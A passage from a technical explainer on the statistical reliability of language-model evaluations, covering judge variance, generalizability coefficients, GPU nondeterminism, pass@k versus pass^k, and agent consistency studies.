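V(s) is the true variance between systems, V(si) is the system-by-item variance and V(sj) is the system-by-judge variance. V(sij) is the variance from a judge's particular reaction to one system's answer to one item, and V(e) is the noise between runs. The numbers of items, judges and runs are nᵢ, nⱼ and nᵣ. The coefficient is the measurement reliability to expect from that design. Varying the prompt as well adds a term, V(sp)/nₚ, and more interactions. If the pilot scores each answer only once, the tester can't separate V(sij) from V(e).

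Suppose a pilot finds a variance of 0.10 between systems, 0.60 for system by item and 0.05 for system by judge, and the other terms are zero. With one judge and 30 items, the coefficient is

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.60/30 + 0.05/1) = 0.10 / 0.17 = 0.59

| Judges | Items | Scores per system | Error variance | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 0.070 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 0.052 | 0.66 |
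| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.050 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 30 | 60 | 0.045 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 30 | 300 | 0.025 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 60 | 300 | 0.020 | 0.83 |

Using ten times as many questions raises the coefficient only from 0.59 to 0.66. With one judge it cannot exceed 0.10 / 0.15 = 0.67, because the judge's preference for certain systems carries over from question to question and doesn't average out. Two judges with 30 questions give a higher coefficient than one judge with any number of questions. However, adding judges doesn't make up for having too few questions. With 300 scores per system, five judges and 60 questions give a higher coefficient than ten judges and 30 questions.

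Like all measures of reliability, the coefficient also depends on how much the systems differ. A tester who wants a figure in points can calculate the *minimum detectable difference*, which is 1.96 × √(2 × error variance). In the example, with 30 items, it is 0.73 points for one judge and 0.59 for two. An observed gap smaller than the minimum detectable difference could easily be measurement error.

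### How far one judge can get

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, estimated this single-judge limit, or ceiling, on real benchmarks. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its data are available only from the author on request. Anand took questions from three public benchmarks of open-ended requests (MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2) and had 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt setups) answer them. A fourth set contained questions Anand had selected because systems' scores on them differed widely. Nine judges scored every answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5.

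| Question set | Ceiling, nine judges | Judges needed for 0.8 | Ceiling, six judges | Judges needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 25 | 0.798 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 7 | 0.829 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 2 | 0.918 | 1 |
| Selected questions | 0.746 | 2 | 0.929 | 1 |

The numbers of judges assume 30 questions. The panel of nine included a model chosen for being weak, an older model, and a second copy of one judge that Anand accessed through another provider. The panel of six left these out and is closer to what a tester would choose today. With those six, one judge can reach the conventional threshold of 0.8 on three of the four sets. On MT-Bench, the ceiling is just below 0.8, but its confidence interval runs from 0.68 to 0.87, so it is unclear whether one judge would be enough.

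The ceiling also depends on what counts as a system. On MT-Bench, more than half of the variance between systems came from the prompt setups rather than the models. When Anand treated the model alone as the system, the nine-judge ceiling fell from 0.60 to 0.40. A benchmark can therefore separate 42 combinations of model and prompt better than the 14 models alone.

The scoring instructions also matter. Anand used one general set for all the questions. MT-Bench's own instructions include a scale from 1 to 10 and reference answers for some questions. With the same eight judges, these instructions raised MT-Bench's ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798 and reduced the number of judges needed for 0.8 from 18 to 3, at no extra cost per score.

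Anand also collected 17 improvements on MT-Bench reported in other papers. Their median was 0.17 points on the 0–5 scale, and all 17 were smaller than 0.54, the minimum detectable difference for one judge and 80 questions. The improvements may still be real, because Anand's threshold applies to two systems from a varied group, whereas papers often compare a model with a modified version of itself. A judge may react to both versions in much the same way, which would make smaller differences detectable.

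Human raters also favour particular systems. On SummEval, a set of news summaries with human ratings, Anand divided the variance from this favouritism by the true variance between systems. The ratio was 0.07 to 0.13 for language-model judges, 0.34 for experts and 0.67 for crowd workers.

### Asking which answer is better

The single-judge ceiling is close to 1 when judges compare two answers instead of scoring one. Anand compared 12 systems against GPT-4o-mini on 24 questions and asked four judges which answer was better. For the 11 systems with complete data, the ceiling was 0.986, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.00. This is probably because two judges who use a scale differently can still prefer the same answer.

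A test with a high ceiling can still miss small differences. The systems in this experiment won between 10% and 87% of their comparisons, and such a wide range makes any test look more reliable. With one judge and 500 questions, the minimum detectable difference was still about 10 percentage points.

A system's win rate was also 8.6 points higher when the judge saw its answer first than when the judge saw it second. The median improvement in 53 published comparisons was 7.0 points, so a tester who always shows the new system first could report an improvement of typical size even if the new system is no better. The generalizability coefficient does not reveal this bias, because an advantage that every system shares cancels out. Its ceiling was 0.996 when Anand always showed the system's answer first. Testers can remove the average bias by running each comparison in both orders.

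### A cache that hid the noise

Anand's study also nearly reported that judges are perfectly consistent. It sent requests through a gateway, a service that forwards them to the companies running the models. When Anand repeated a request, the gateway at first returned a stored copy of the earlier reply instead of sending the request to the judge again. As a result, 99.8% of the repeats were identical to the last character, and the estimated noise between runs was zero. Anand noticed the problem because the study had recorded an identifier for every response. Any study that repeats requests through such a service can make the same mistake, which would be hard to spot from the scores alone.

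### Letting judges take turns

Having every judge score every answer multiplies the number of scores a test needs. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) propose in *CyclicJudge* that judges take turns. The first judge scores one answer, the second scores the next, and so on, returning to the first judge after the last. Each judge scores the same number of answers, so strict and lenient judges balance out, and the test needs no more scores than it would with one judge.

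They tested the idea with five models that both answered the questions and judged the answers. They split the variance of each model's average score into parts due to the questions, repeated answers, judges and everything else. When one judge drawn at random from the five scored one answer to each of MT-Bench's 80 questions, differences in the judges' strictness accounted for more than 94% of this variance.

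That figure overstates the problem for a leaderboard, where the same judge usually scores every model and its general strictness cancels out. A judge changes the ranking only if it is stricter with some models than with others. This happened with the small Qwen model, which came last in the panel's ranking but tied for first when it was the judge.

| Method, with five judge calls per question | How often the top model differed from the panel's |
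|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 51% |
| A random judge for each answer | 33% |
| All five judges on one answer | 27% |
| Judges taking turns | 20% |

With 50 calls per question, the figure fell to 0.2% for judges taking turns but stayed at about half for a single judge. The top three models were within 0.14 points of one another on a ten-point scale, so changes at the top were likely. On MindEval, a benchmark of mental-health conversations, a single judge chose a different top model in only 20% of trials, and every method with several judges always matched the panel. In both cases, Zhu and colleagues treated the ranking from the same five judges' average scores as correct, which favours methods that use all five.

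### The error in an average score

When a tester wants to know how accurate a single average is, such as the share of a model's replies that are safe, a judge's general strictness counts as error because there is no comparison with a second system in which it could cancel out. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies generalizability theory to such averages and calls the result *total evaluation error*.

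One example is AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, which also paid Messing's salary for the work. Three judges rated 141 items, each a request and one model's response, as safe or unsafe. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated average, and their disagreements about particular items accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the judges' instructions accounted for less than 0.5% on its own, but its effect varied between judges, which added 12.4%. Three judges are too few for precise estimates, but the judge-related share stayed between 68% and 83% whichever judge Messing left out.

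The usual standard error assumes that the choice of items is the only source of error. In this study and a similar one on political ideology, it was 53% to 70% too small, so a corrected confidence interval would be about two to three times as wide. More data can make the mistake worse. Messing also used judges to score matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two answers is better. With 2,000 matches, the usual 95% interval contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time. Each added match narrows the interval around the result for one judge and one prompt, which may not be close to that average.

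In the projections for AILuminate, moving from one judge and one prompt to three of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five prompts and scoring everything eight times would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

The results were very different on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge that needs no judge. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, and the three prompt terms together accounted for 2.7%. A tester with a limited budget should therefore ask more questions first, and try other prompts only after using all the available questions. Asking each question three times under one prompt gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as this plan.

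However, the 2.7% excludes a fifth prompt that Messing tried, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter. The models' replies to it were often cut off before they reached an answer. If Messing had kept that prompt and marked those replies wrong, the prompt share would have been 70%. Leaving it out is reasonable, because the theory assumes that prompts are *exchangeable*, meaning that each one is an equally good example of the prompts the tester has in mind. The 2.7% therefore applies to careful testers. Ordinary users sometimes write bad prompts, so measuring how well the model works for them requires a different sample of prompts.

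### Errors in rankings and errors in levels

The same scores can be reliable for ranking things and unreliable for measuring their level. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026), the judges were seven models from different companies. They scored 13 measures, such as sentiment and political risk, in 1,946 transcripts of company managers answering analysts' questions.

On average, 34.4% of the variation in scores came from differences between the documents. Another 33.4% came from some models giving higher scores than others overall, and the remaining 32.2% came from models' reactions to particular documents and from noise. Boustanifar and Mansouri also calculated the equivalents of the consistency and absolute-agreement ICCs for the average of all seven models, which divides both kinds of error by seven. The coefficients averaged 0.84 for consistency, which concerns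 rankings, and 0.72 for absolute agreement, which concerns levels. For the measure of how uncertain managers sounded, they were 0.90 and 0.65. An investor could use the averaged uncertainty scores to find the companies whose managers sounded most uncertain that year, but not to apply a fixed cut-off that another researcher had set with different models.

The results also varied greatly by measure. Differences between documents accounted for 74% of the variation in sentiment but only 4% for a measure that looked much more objective, the number of specific details, such as names and dates, divided by the number of words. The models reported very different word counts for the same text. When Boustanifar and Mansouri substituted the true word count, the average rank correlation between models rose from 0.23 to 0.47. The seven models were inexpensive ones available in November 2025. Newer, more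 advanced models disagreed less, but still substantially.

### This set of questions or all similar questions

Even without judges, a score can have two margins of error because it can estimate two kinds of accuracy. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions.

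Suppose a model answers 100 questions ten times and always gets the same 80 right. Its benchmark accuracy is 80%, and another run would presumably give the same result. But on a different set of 100 similar questions, it might have gotten 75 or 85 right. The standard error of its generalized accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points, which gives an interval of roughly 72% to 88% that more runs can't narrow.

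A second model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly on each run. Its ten runs amount to 1,000 independent tries, so the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or 1.3 points, for both kinds of accuracy. The two models have the same average, but all the variation is between questions for the first model and between runs of the same question for the second.

NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, gives a real example of this difference. A group of models averaged about 83% both on questions about simple tables and on questions about whether an argument is logically valid. Their results on the table questions varied less between runs of the same question, but more between questions, than their results on the logic questions.

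Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks and recommend *generalized linear mixed models*, which estimate the ability of each model and the difficulty of each question together. These gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but they require more assumptions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so anyone who claims that one model is better should specify which measure they mean. Generalized accuracy also requires a population that the questions represent. Benchmark developers rarely draw questions at random from a defined population, so even the wider interval for generalized accuracy may be too narrow for tasks unlike those in the test.

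The choice of which variation to include affects published rankings. The intervals on the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work through a computer's command line, reflect only the variation between repeated runs of the same 89 tasks. They separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing recalculated the intervals to include differences between tasks and between harnesses, they overlapped for all 16 pairs.

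### Judges who use the scale differently

Most of these calculations treat a rating as an ordinary number, so the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. Judges may not use the scale that way, and some rarely give a low rating. *Item response models*, which come from educational testing, estimate the threshold each judge uses between one rating and the next.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, used a model of this type for seven judges:

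probability of a rating of k or higher = 1 / (1 + exp[−a(q − bₖ)])

Here q is the quality of the answer, and bₖ is the quality at which the judge becomes more likely than not to give a rating of at least k. The parameter a measures how sharply the ratings separate better answers from worse ones. The judge's instructions can change a and bₖ but not q. Choi and colleagues gave each judge its original instructions and three versions slightly altered with typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms.

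They report two figures for each judge. *Marginal reliability* is the share of the variance in estimated quality that is not due to uncertainty in the estimates, and they accept values above 0.7. Their measure of prompt consistency is how much the spread in quality among answers with the same rating changes between versions of the instructions. They accept values below 0.1.

A judge can pass one of these tests and fail the other. When Gemini 2.5 Flash rated images, its marginal reliability was at least 0.92, but the spread changed by at least ten times the acceptable amount. When it rated summaries for factual consistency with their sources, the spread changed by an acceptable 0.07, but marginal reliability was only 0.55. More detailed instructions mostly made judges less sensitive to small changes in wording, and moving from a three-point to a five-point scale improved marginal reliability.

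In this model, all four sets of ratings come from the same judge, so q is best understood as that judge's own view of an answer, which may not match anyone else's. The judges' marginal reliability was high for images, at 0.80 to 0.96, but their ratings had almost no correlation with human ratings of the same images. For text, the correlations with human ratings were between 0.2 and 0.5.

### Additive effects and shared errors

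The variance components add up to the total only if the effects are additive and independent, which can't be exactly true near the end of a scale. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash gave its own answers an average of 9.88 out of 10, which left almost no room for a better system to score higher. The calculations also count complicated interactions as noise, such as when a prompt helps only weak models and only on hard questions. Messing found that the three-way interactions on AILuminate were real but too small to matter, and that violating the assumptions in simulations biased the results by at most 9%. Other tests may violate the assumptions in ways these simulations didn't cover.

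A more serious limitation is that an error shared by all the judges looks like a real difference between systems. If every judge overrates long answers, systems that write them get high scores from the whole panel. The calculation counts the resulting differences in score as true variance, which raises the generalizability coefficient. Anand found that answer length explained 13% to 17% of the variance between systems on the public benchmarks. Some of that may be legitimate, since a longer answer can be a better one, but the judges' scores alone can't show how much.

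To find out, a tester needs a standard from outside the panel. On SummEval, Anand increased the number of judges from one to nine and the number of summaries per system from ten to 50. The generalizability coefficient rose from 0.71 to 0.96, but Kendall's tau between the judges' and experts' rankings of the systems rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

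## Experiments that repeat the same test

A variance component for runs measures how much scores change when a tester repeats a request, but it doesn't identify the cause. Some of the change comes from deliberate randomness. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or word fragment) a score z, and the software usually picks one at random, with a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. If there are only two candidates and their scores differ by 1, the software picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. At temperature zero it always picks the token with the highest score, which engineers call *greedy decoding*. Atil and colleagues found that identical requests often produce different outputs even at this setting, although greedy decoding should make them the same.

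### Rounding, batches and server load

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A model performs billions of such operations for each token. The differences are tiny, but they change the output when two tokens are almost equally likely, and the two runs then continue from different words.

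*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes the changing order in ordinary text generation to the number of requests a server processes together. It rejects a common explanation, that the many parallel threads on a graphics processor (GPU) finish in an unpredictable sequence. Repeating one matrix multiplication a thousand times on the same data gives exactly the same result every time. But multiplying one row on its own gives a different result from multiplying it as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, because the software divides up the sums differently. Servers process simultaneous requests in batches, whose size depends on how busy the server is. One user's answer can therefore change with the number of other people using the service, which the user cannot see.

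Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how large the effect can be. They ran four small open models with greedy decoding under 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. They ran each configuration in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, and again in a 32-bit format, which rounds much less. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points, on AIME 2024 (30 competition problems) and MATH500 (500 mathematics problems). The first two models are reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer.

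| Model | AIME, 16-bit | AIME, 32-bit | MATH500, 16-bit | MATH500, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.7 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The standard deviation of 9.2 points is probably partly luck. If changes on different problems are independent, the expected standard deviation is at most √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points, reached only if the model has a 50% chance of solving each problem. A standard deviation estimated from 12 configurations is typically off by about a fifth of its value. The MATH500 figures are more typical of a large test. More than 90% of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's 16-bit answers on MATH500 diverged at some point between configurations, yet its accuracy moved by only about a point. All four models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the effect may be larger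 or smaller in today's largest models.

### What fixing the computation removes, and what it hides

Running everything in 32 bits nearly eliminates the differences but doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores a model's weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged. Thinking Machines instead keeps 16-bit arithmetic and makes the order of additions the same for every batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also attributes the differences to the order of additions changing with batch size. It reports that, with deterministic inference, two separate training runs of an 8-billion-parameter model produced identical curves.

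Neither method guarantees the same output on different types of GPU. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran seven matrix multiplications on three NVIDIA GPU models. With LayerCast, none of the seven gave identical results on all three, though the differences were at most about five millionths of the size of the output. Cooper and colleagues wrote routines that choose the order of additions based only on the size of the matrices, and with these all seven results matched exactly. The routines cover most, but not all, of a model's computation.

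Some variation that looks like hardware noise comes from changes in the prompt. The prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so a test that runs past midnight sends the model a different text. Cooper and colleagues found that this alone could make up to 37.6% of prompts give different outputs on different GPUs. Anand's cache had the opposite effect, hiding real variation between runs.

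Exact reproducibility lets an engineer replay a failure, an auditor check a past answer, and a tester be sure that a changed output comes from something she changed. But it doesn't make the model any more certain. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "have" a probability of 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Fixing the order of additions determines which word the model picks on that system, but a software update or a slightly different prompt could reverse the result.

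If an agent solves a task in half of its ordinary runs, fixing the computation makes it solve the task either every time or never. The repeated runs then look consistent, and the tester can't tell that the agent would ordinarily succeed only half the time. Fixing the random seed has the same effect at higher temperatures. A tester who wants to know how often the agent would succeed has to let the runs vary. Agents also depend on things outside the model, such as search results, which may change between runs even if the model's computation doesn't.

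With random sampling, numerical differences matter less as the number of runs grows. Yuan and colleagues also ran the models at a temperature of 0.7 and compared average AIME scores across six configurations. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in 16 bits, the standard deviation was 1.7 points with 16 runs per problem and 0.4 with 64. In 32 bits, it was 1.2 points with 16 runs and 0.7 with 64. The more precise format had the larger spread at 64 runs, which suggests that most of the remaining variation came from random sampling. They recommend averaging several sampled runs where the budget allows, and using 32 bits for a single greedy run.

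### At least one success, or nothing but successes

*Pass@k* is the chance of at least one success in k tries. *Pass^k* is the chance of k successes in k tries. If an agent solves a task with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, then for that task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

The tester calculates these for each task and then averages over the tasks. When k is 1, both equal ordinary accuracy.

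Suppose two agents each average 50%. The first always solves the same half of the tasks and fails the rest. The second solves each task half the time.

| Agent | Average accuracy | pass^5 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves half the tasks | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Solves every task half the time | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

For the second agent, pass^5 is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03, and pass@5 is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 0.97. This agent is much the better of the two for writing a short program if automatic tests can identify an attempt that works. It would be very poor at handling refunds, because each attempt affects a different customer and no one selects the successful ones.

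Raising an observed success rate to the power k overstates pass^k on average. If an agent succeeds in three runs out of five, this method estimates pass^2 as 0.6², or 0.36. Counting the pairs of runs in which both succeed avoids the bias. Three of the ten possible pairs meet that condition, so the estimate is 0.30.

### Fifteen models, five runs each

Rabanser and colleagues used repeated runs as the starting point for a wider study of agents, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two benchmarks. The first was GAIA, with 165 tasks that involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. The second was τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated airline customers. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors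 in the other 24.

Rabanser and colleagues had every agent attempt every task five times. They also reworded each task five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the tools and data. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was, and they used GPT-4o to check the records for broken rules. They calculated twelve measures in four groups. Each measure ranges from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

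| Group | Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)², where p is a task's success rate over the runs |
| | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference in how often two runs use each type of action |
| | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of steps to edit to turn one run's sequence into another's |
| | Resources | Falls as cost, time and number of calls vary more between runs |
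| Robustness | Tool faults | Accuracy with faults divided by normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| | Environment | The same ratio after changes of format |
| | Prompt | The same ratio after rewording |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | How often a success received higher confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and result |
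| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the violations |

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide serious damage done by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low for all the models, so agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. From run to run, agents chose similar types of action but performed them in a different order. The amount of computing they used also varied widely, especially on GAIA.

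The other groups gave mixed results. Tool faults and format changes had little effect on most models, but rewording the instructions reduced some models' accuracy much more than others'. Newer models, especially Claude models, gave confidence ratings that were closer to their actual accuracy on average, but on GAIA they were no better at identifying which individual tasks they had failed. Newer models also broke fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund.

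Consistency often fell as models got larger, although calibration, robustness and safety generally improved. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs.

The small overall gain is partly due to how the score is calculated. Tests of tool faults and format changes make up two-ninths of the score, and most models were already close to the maximum on both, which limited how much improvement elsewhere could raise the total. The temperature settings may also have lowered newer models' scores. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models don't allow this, so they ran on their providers' default settings. Some of the reasoning models' variation may therefore come from random sampling, which the older models didn't have.

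### Reliable failure also counts as consistency

The outcome measure is 1 for a task that an agent always or never solves, and 0 for one that it solves half the time. This separates the two agents that average 50%, which score 1 and 0, but it also gives a perfect score to an agent that fails every task. An agent with a 5% chance of solving each task scores (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81, and one with a 70% chance scores (1.40 − 1)² = 0.16. The second agent is far more useful but less consistent by this measure.

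This could also explain why smaller models were often more consistent, since they may fail the same tasks every time. Rabanser and colleagues similarly say that some models became more consistent on GAIA's harder tasks, probably because they nearly always failed them. To separate the two explanations, a tester could compare models only on tasks that each of them solves at least sometimes, or report pass^k, which gives no credit for failure.

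Five runs also make agents look more consistent than they are. If a task is a true coin flip, the measure should be 0. In five runs, though, the agent can't succeed exactly two and a half times:

1. It succeeds in none or all of the runs with a probability of 2/32, and the score is 1.
2. It succeeds in one or four with a probability of 10/32, and the score is 0.36.
3. It succeeds in two or three with a probability of 20/32, and the score is 0.04.
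4. The average score is (2 × 1 + 10 × 0.36 + 20 × 0.04) / 32 = 0.20.

The bias shrinks as tasks become more predictable and disappears for tasks that an agent always solves or always fails. For an average over many tasks, the correction with five runs is (5 × score − 1) / 4, so a reported 0.60 becomes 0.50. Since every agent had five runs, the bias doesn't favour one over another on average. But it shrinks the gaps between agents by a fifth and makes their scores look too high compared with those from a study with more runs.

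### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

Two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can differ in how predictably they fail. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent with 100% accuracy would also be perfectly consistent, but they note that current agents are far from that on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks.

The possible size of such differences depends on the average accuracy. At 50%, pass^5 can be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.50. At 90%, it can range from 0.59 to 0.90, which is still a large difference for an airline. At 99%, the range is only 0.95 to 0.99. The objection therefore becomes stronger as accuracy approaches 100%, at least for repeats of the same task. High accuracy on a benchmark does not limit how far an agent's performance can fall when the wording or the data change.

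Rabanser and colleagues list several limitations of their study. They used two benchmarks with one harness for each, and another harness could give different results. They used a language model to judge safety, and their choice of measures and weights was subjective. They also note that an agent may need a temperature above zero to reach its best accuracy, in which case their results overestimate how reliable it can be.

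### Sixty-four runs of each question

Mustahsan and colleagues at the search company You.com ran far more repeats but used fewer measures. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, each of the 165 GAIA questions 64 times. They also tested eight set-ups on 50 questions from FRAMES, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several documents. The table extends the earlier comparison on the hard GAIA questions to the easier ones and to FRAMES. The ICC is again the share of variance that lies between questions, and the last column is the chance that two runs of the same question get different scores.

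| Test | Model | Accuracy | ICC | Two runs differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, easy | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.56 | 15% |
| | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.77 | 11% |
| GAIA, medium | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.66 | 12% |
| | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.75 | 13% |
| GAIA, hard | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.30 | 9% |
| | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 18% |
| FRAMES | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.74 | 12% |
| | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.50 | 18% |

GPT-5 has the higher ICC at every level of GAIA, but its results changed clearly less often than GPT-4o's only on the easy questions. On the hard questions, GPT-4o would count as more consistent than GPT-5 by Rabanser and colleagues' outcome measure (about 0.83 against 0.63), although it answered fewer than 7% of them correctly. On FRAMES, GPT-5 is less consistent by both the ICC and the last column, as Mustahsan and colleagues also report.

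The other set-ups had ICCs between 0.62 and 0.71 on FRAMES, but the Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek models had no web search, so these figures don't isolate differences between the models. Some of the variation may come from the time limit or the judge rather than the agents. A run that took longer than two minutes counted as wrong, so a slow server could turn a success into a failure. Nobody checked whether the judge, o4-mini, would score the same answer the same way twice.

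Mustahsan and colleagues advise developers who want to replace one agent with another to trust a gain in accuracy only if the ICC also rises. That rule would cast doubt on GPT-5's 14-point lead over GPT-4o on FRAMES. To judge whether the lead is real, developers need the confidence interval for the difference between the two agents' scores. The ICC can fall even when accuracy has really improved, for example if the new agent solves some questions that the old one failed every time.

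### How many runs are enough

The number of runs needed depends on what the tester wants to estimate. To measure the ICC, Mustahsan and colleagues recommend 8 to 16 runs per question for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex reasoning, because the ICC kept falling until they reached those numbers. For GPT-4o on the hard GAIA questions, the ICC was 0.43 with two runs, 0.34 with eight and 0.30 with 64.

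Most of that fall seems to come from their formula, which doesn't subtract the noise that remains in the questions' average scores. That noise is large when there are few runs. If the tester subtracts it, GPT-5's ICC on the hard questions is 0.63 with two runs, the same as with 64. GPT-4o's is 0.20 with two runs, 0.27 with four and 0.28 with eight. A handful of runs may therefore be enough if the test has many questions.

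With a fixed budget, testers can usually estimate average accuracy most precisely by adding questions rather than repeating the same ones, as Messing found on MMLU. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues, the variance between questions is five times the variance between runs. With 400 runs, asking 100 questions four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than asking ten questions 40 times each. But measuring consistency requires at least two runs per question.

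A claim about one particular task needs many more runs. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Rabanser and colleagues respond to NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks by asking for repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and they give their own five runs per task as an example. Five runs are enough to show that many tasks have unstable results, but not to certify that any one task is safe to automate. An agent that fails a task 10% of the time has a 59% chance of passing all five runs. At the usual 95% confidence level, five straight successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%. To show that the rate is below 5%, the tester would need 59 successes in a row.

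## Experiments that change the wording, format or test setup

Repeating a request shows how much a model's output varies when nothing in the test changes. Researchers also change one part of a test, while keeping the underlying problem the same, to find out how much the score depends on that part. They may reword the question or the instructions around it, change the format (such as the labels on the answer options), or run the model in a different harness.

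### Rewording and rerunning

A well-designed experiment of this kind has four steps:

1. Write several versions of each item that should all have the same correct answer.
2. Check that every version still asks the same thing, and discard those that don't.
3. Run the model on every version, and run at least one version more than once.
4. Compare how often answers differ between versions with how often they differ between repeats of one version.

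Many studies don't repeat identical requests to measure how much the answers vary by chance. Hua et al. and Faghih et al. rely on greedy decoding to keep chance out of their results, but identical requests can still get different answers under greedy decoding.

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tests whether a model that acts as a judge changes its verdict when someone rewords its instructions. Each judge evaluated every item four times, twice under each of two instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?". The paper measures the effect of rewording as the judge's agreement with itself on identical instructions minus its agreement between the two wordings.

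Repeating a test with identical instructions can change how sensitive a model appears to be to wording. When the judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash changed 38% of its ratings after the instructions were reworded, but it also changed 33% when it saw identical instructions again. Llama 3 8B changed 33% after the rewording and none on the repeat. Rewording therefore added about 5 percentage points of disagreement for DeepSeek's model and 33 for Llama. Without the repeats, DeepSeek's model would have looked slightly more sensitive to wording than Llama.

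Subtraction makes the effect of wording look small when a judge already contradicts itself, because that judge has little agreement left to lose. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret results from a judge that agrees with itself on fewer than 90% of the items in a task, which excludes the DeepSeek figure above.

An earlier version of their benchmark went wrong at step 2. One instruction swapped the meanings of the two possible answers, so a judge that followed both instructions correctly appeared to contradict itself. The team withdrew that version and rebuilt the benchmark. Software now checks that paired instructions use the same labels in the same direction, but no independent person or model has confirmed that all 40 pairs require the same judgement.

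### Equal averages, different answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions under two wordings, with these results:

| | Right under wording B | Wrong under wording B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right under wording A | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Wrong under wording A | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The model scores 60% both times, so a robustness measure that divides one accuracy by the other, as Rabanser and colleagues' does, gives a perfect 1. But 40 of the 100 marks changed. Observed agreement is 0.60, and the agreement expected by chance is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, so kappa is (0.60 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.17.

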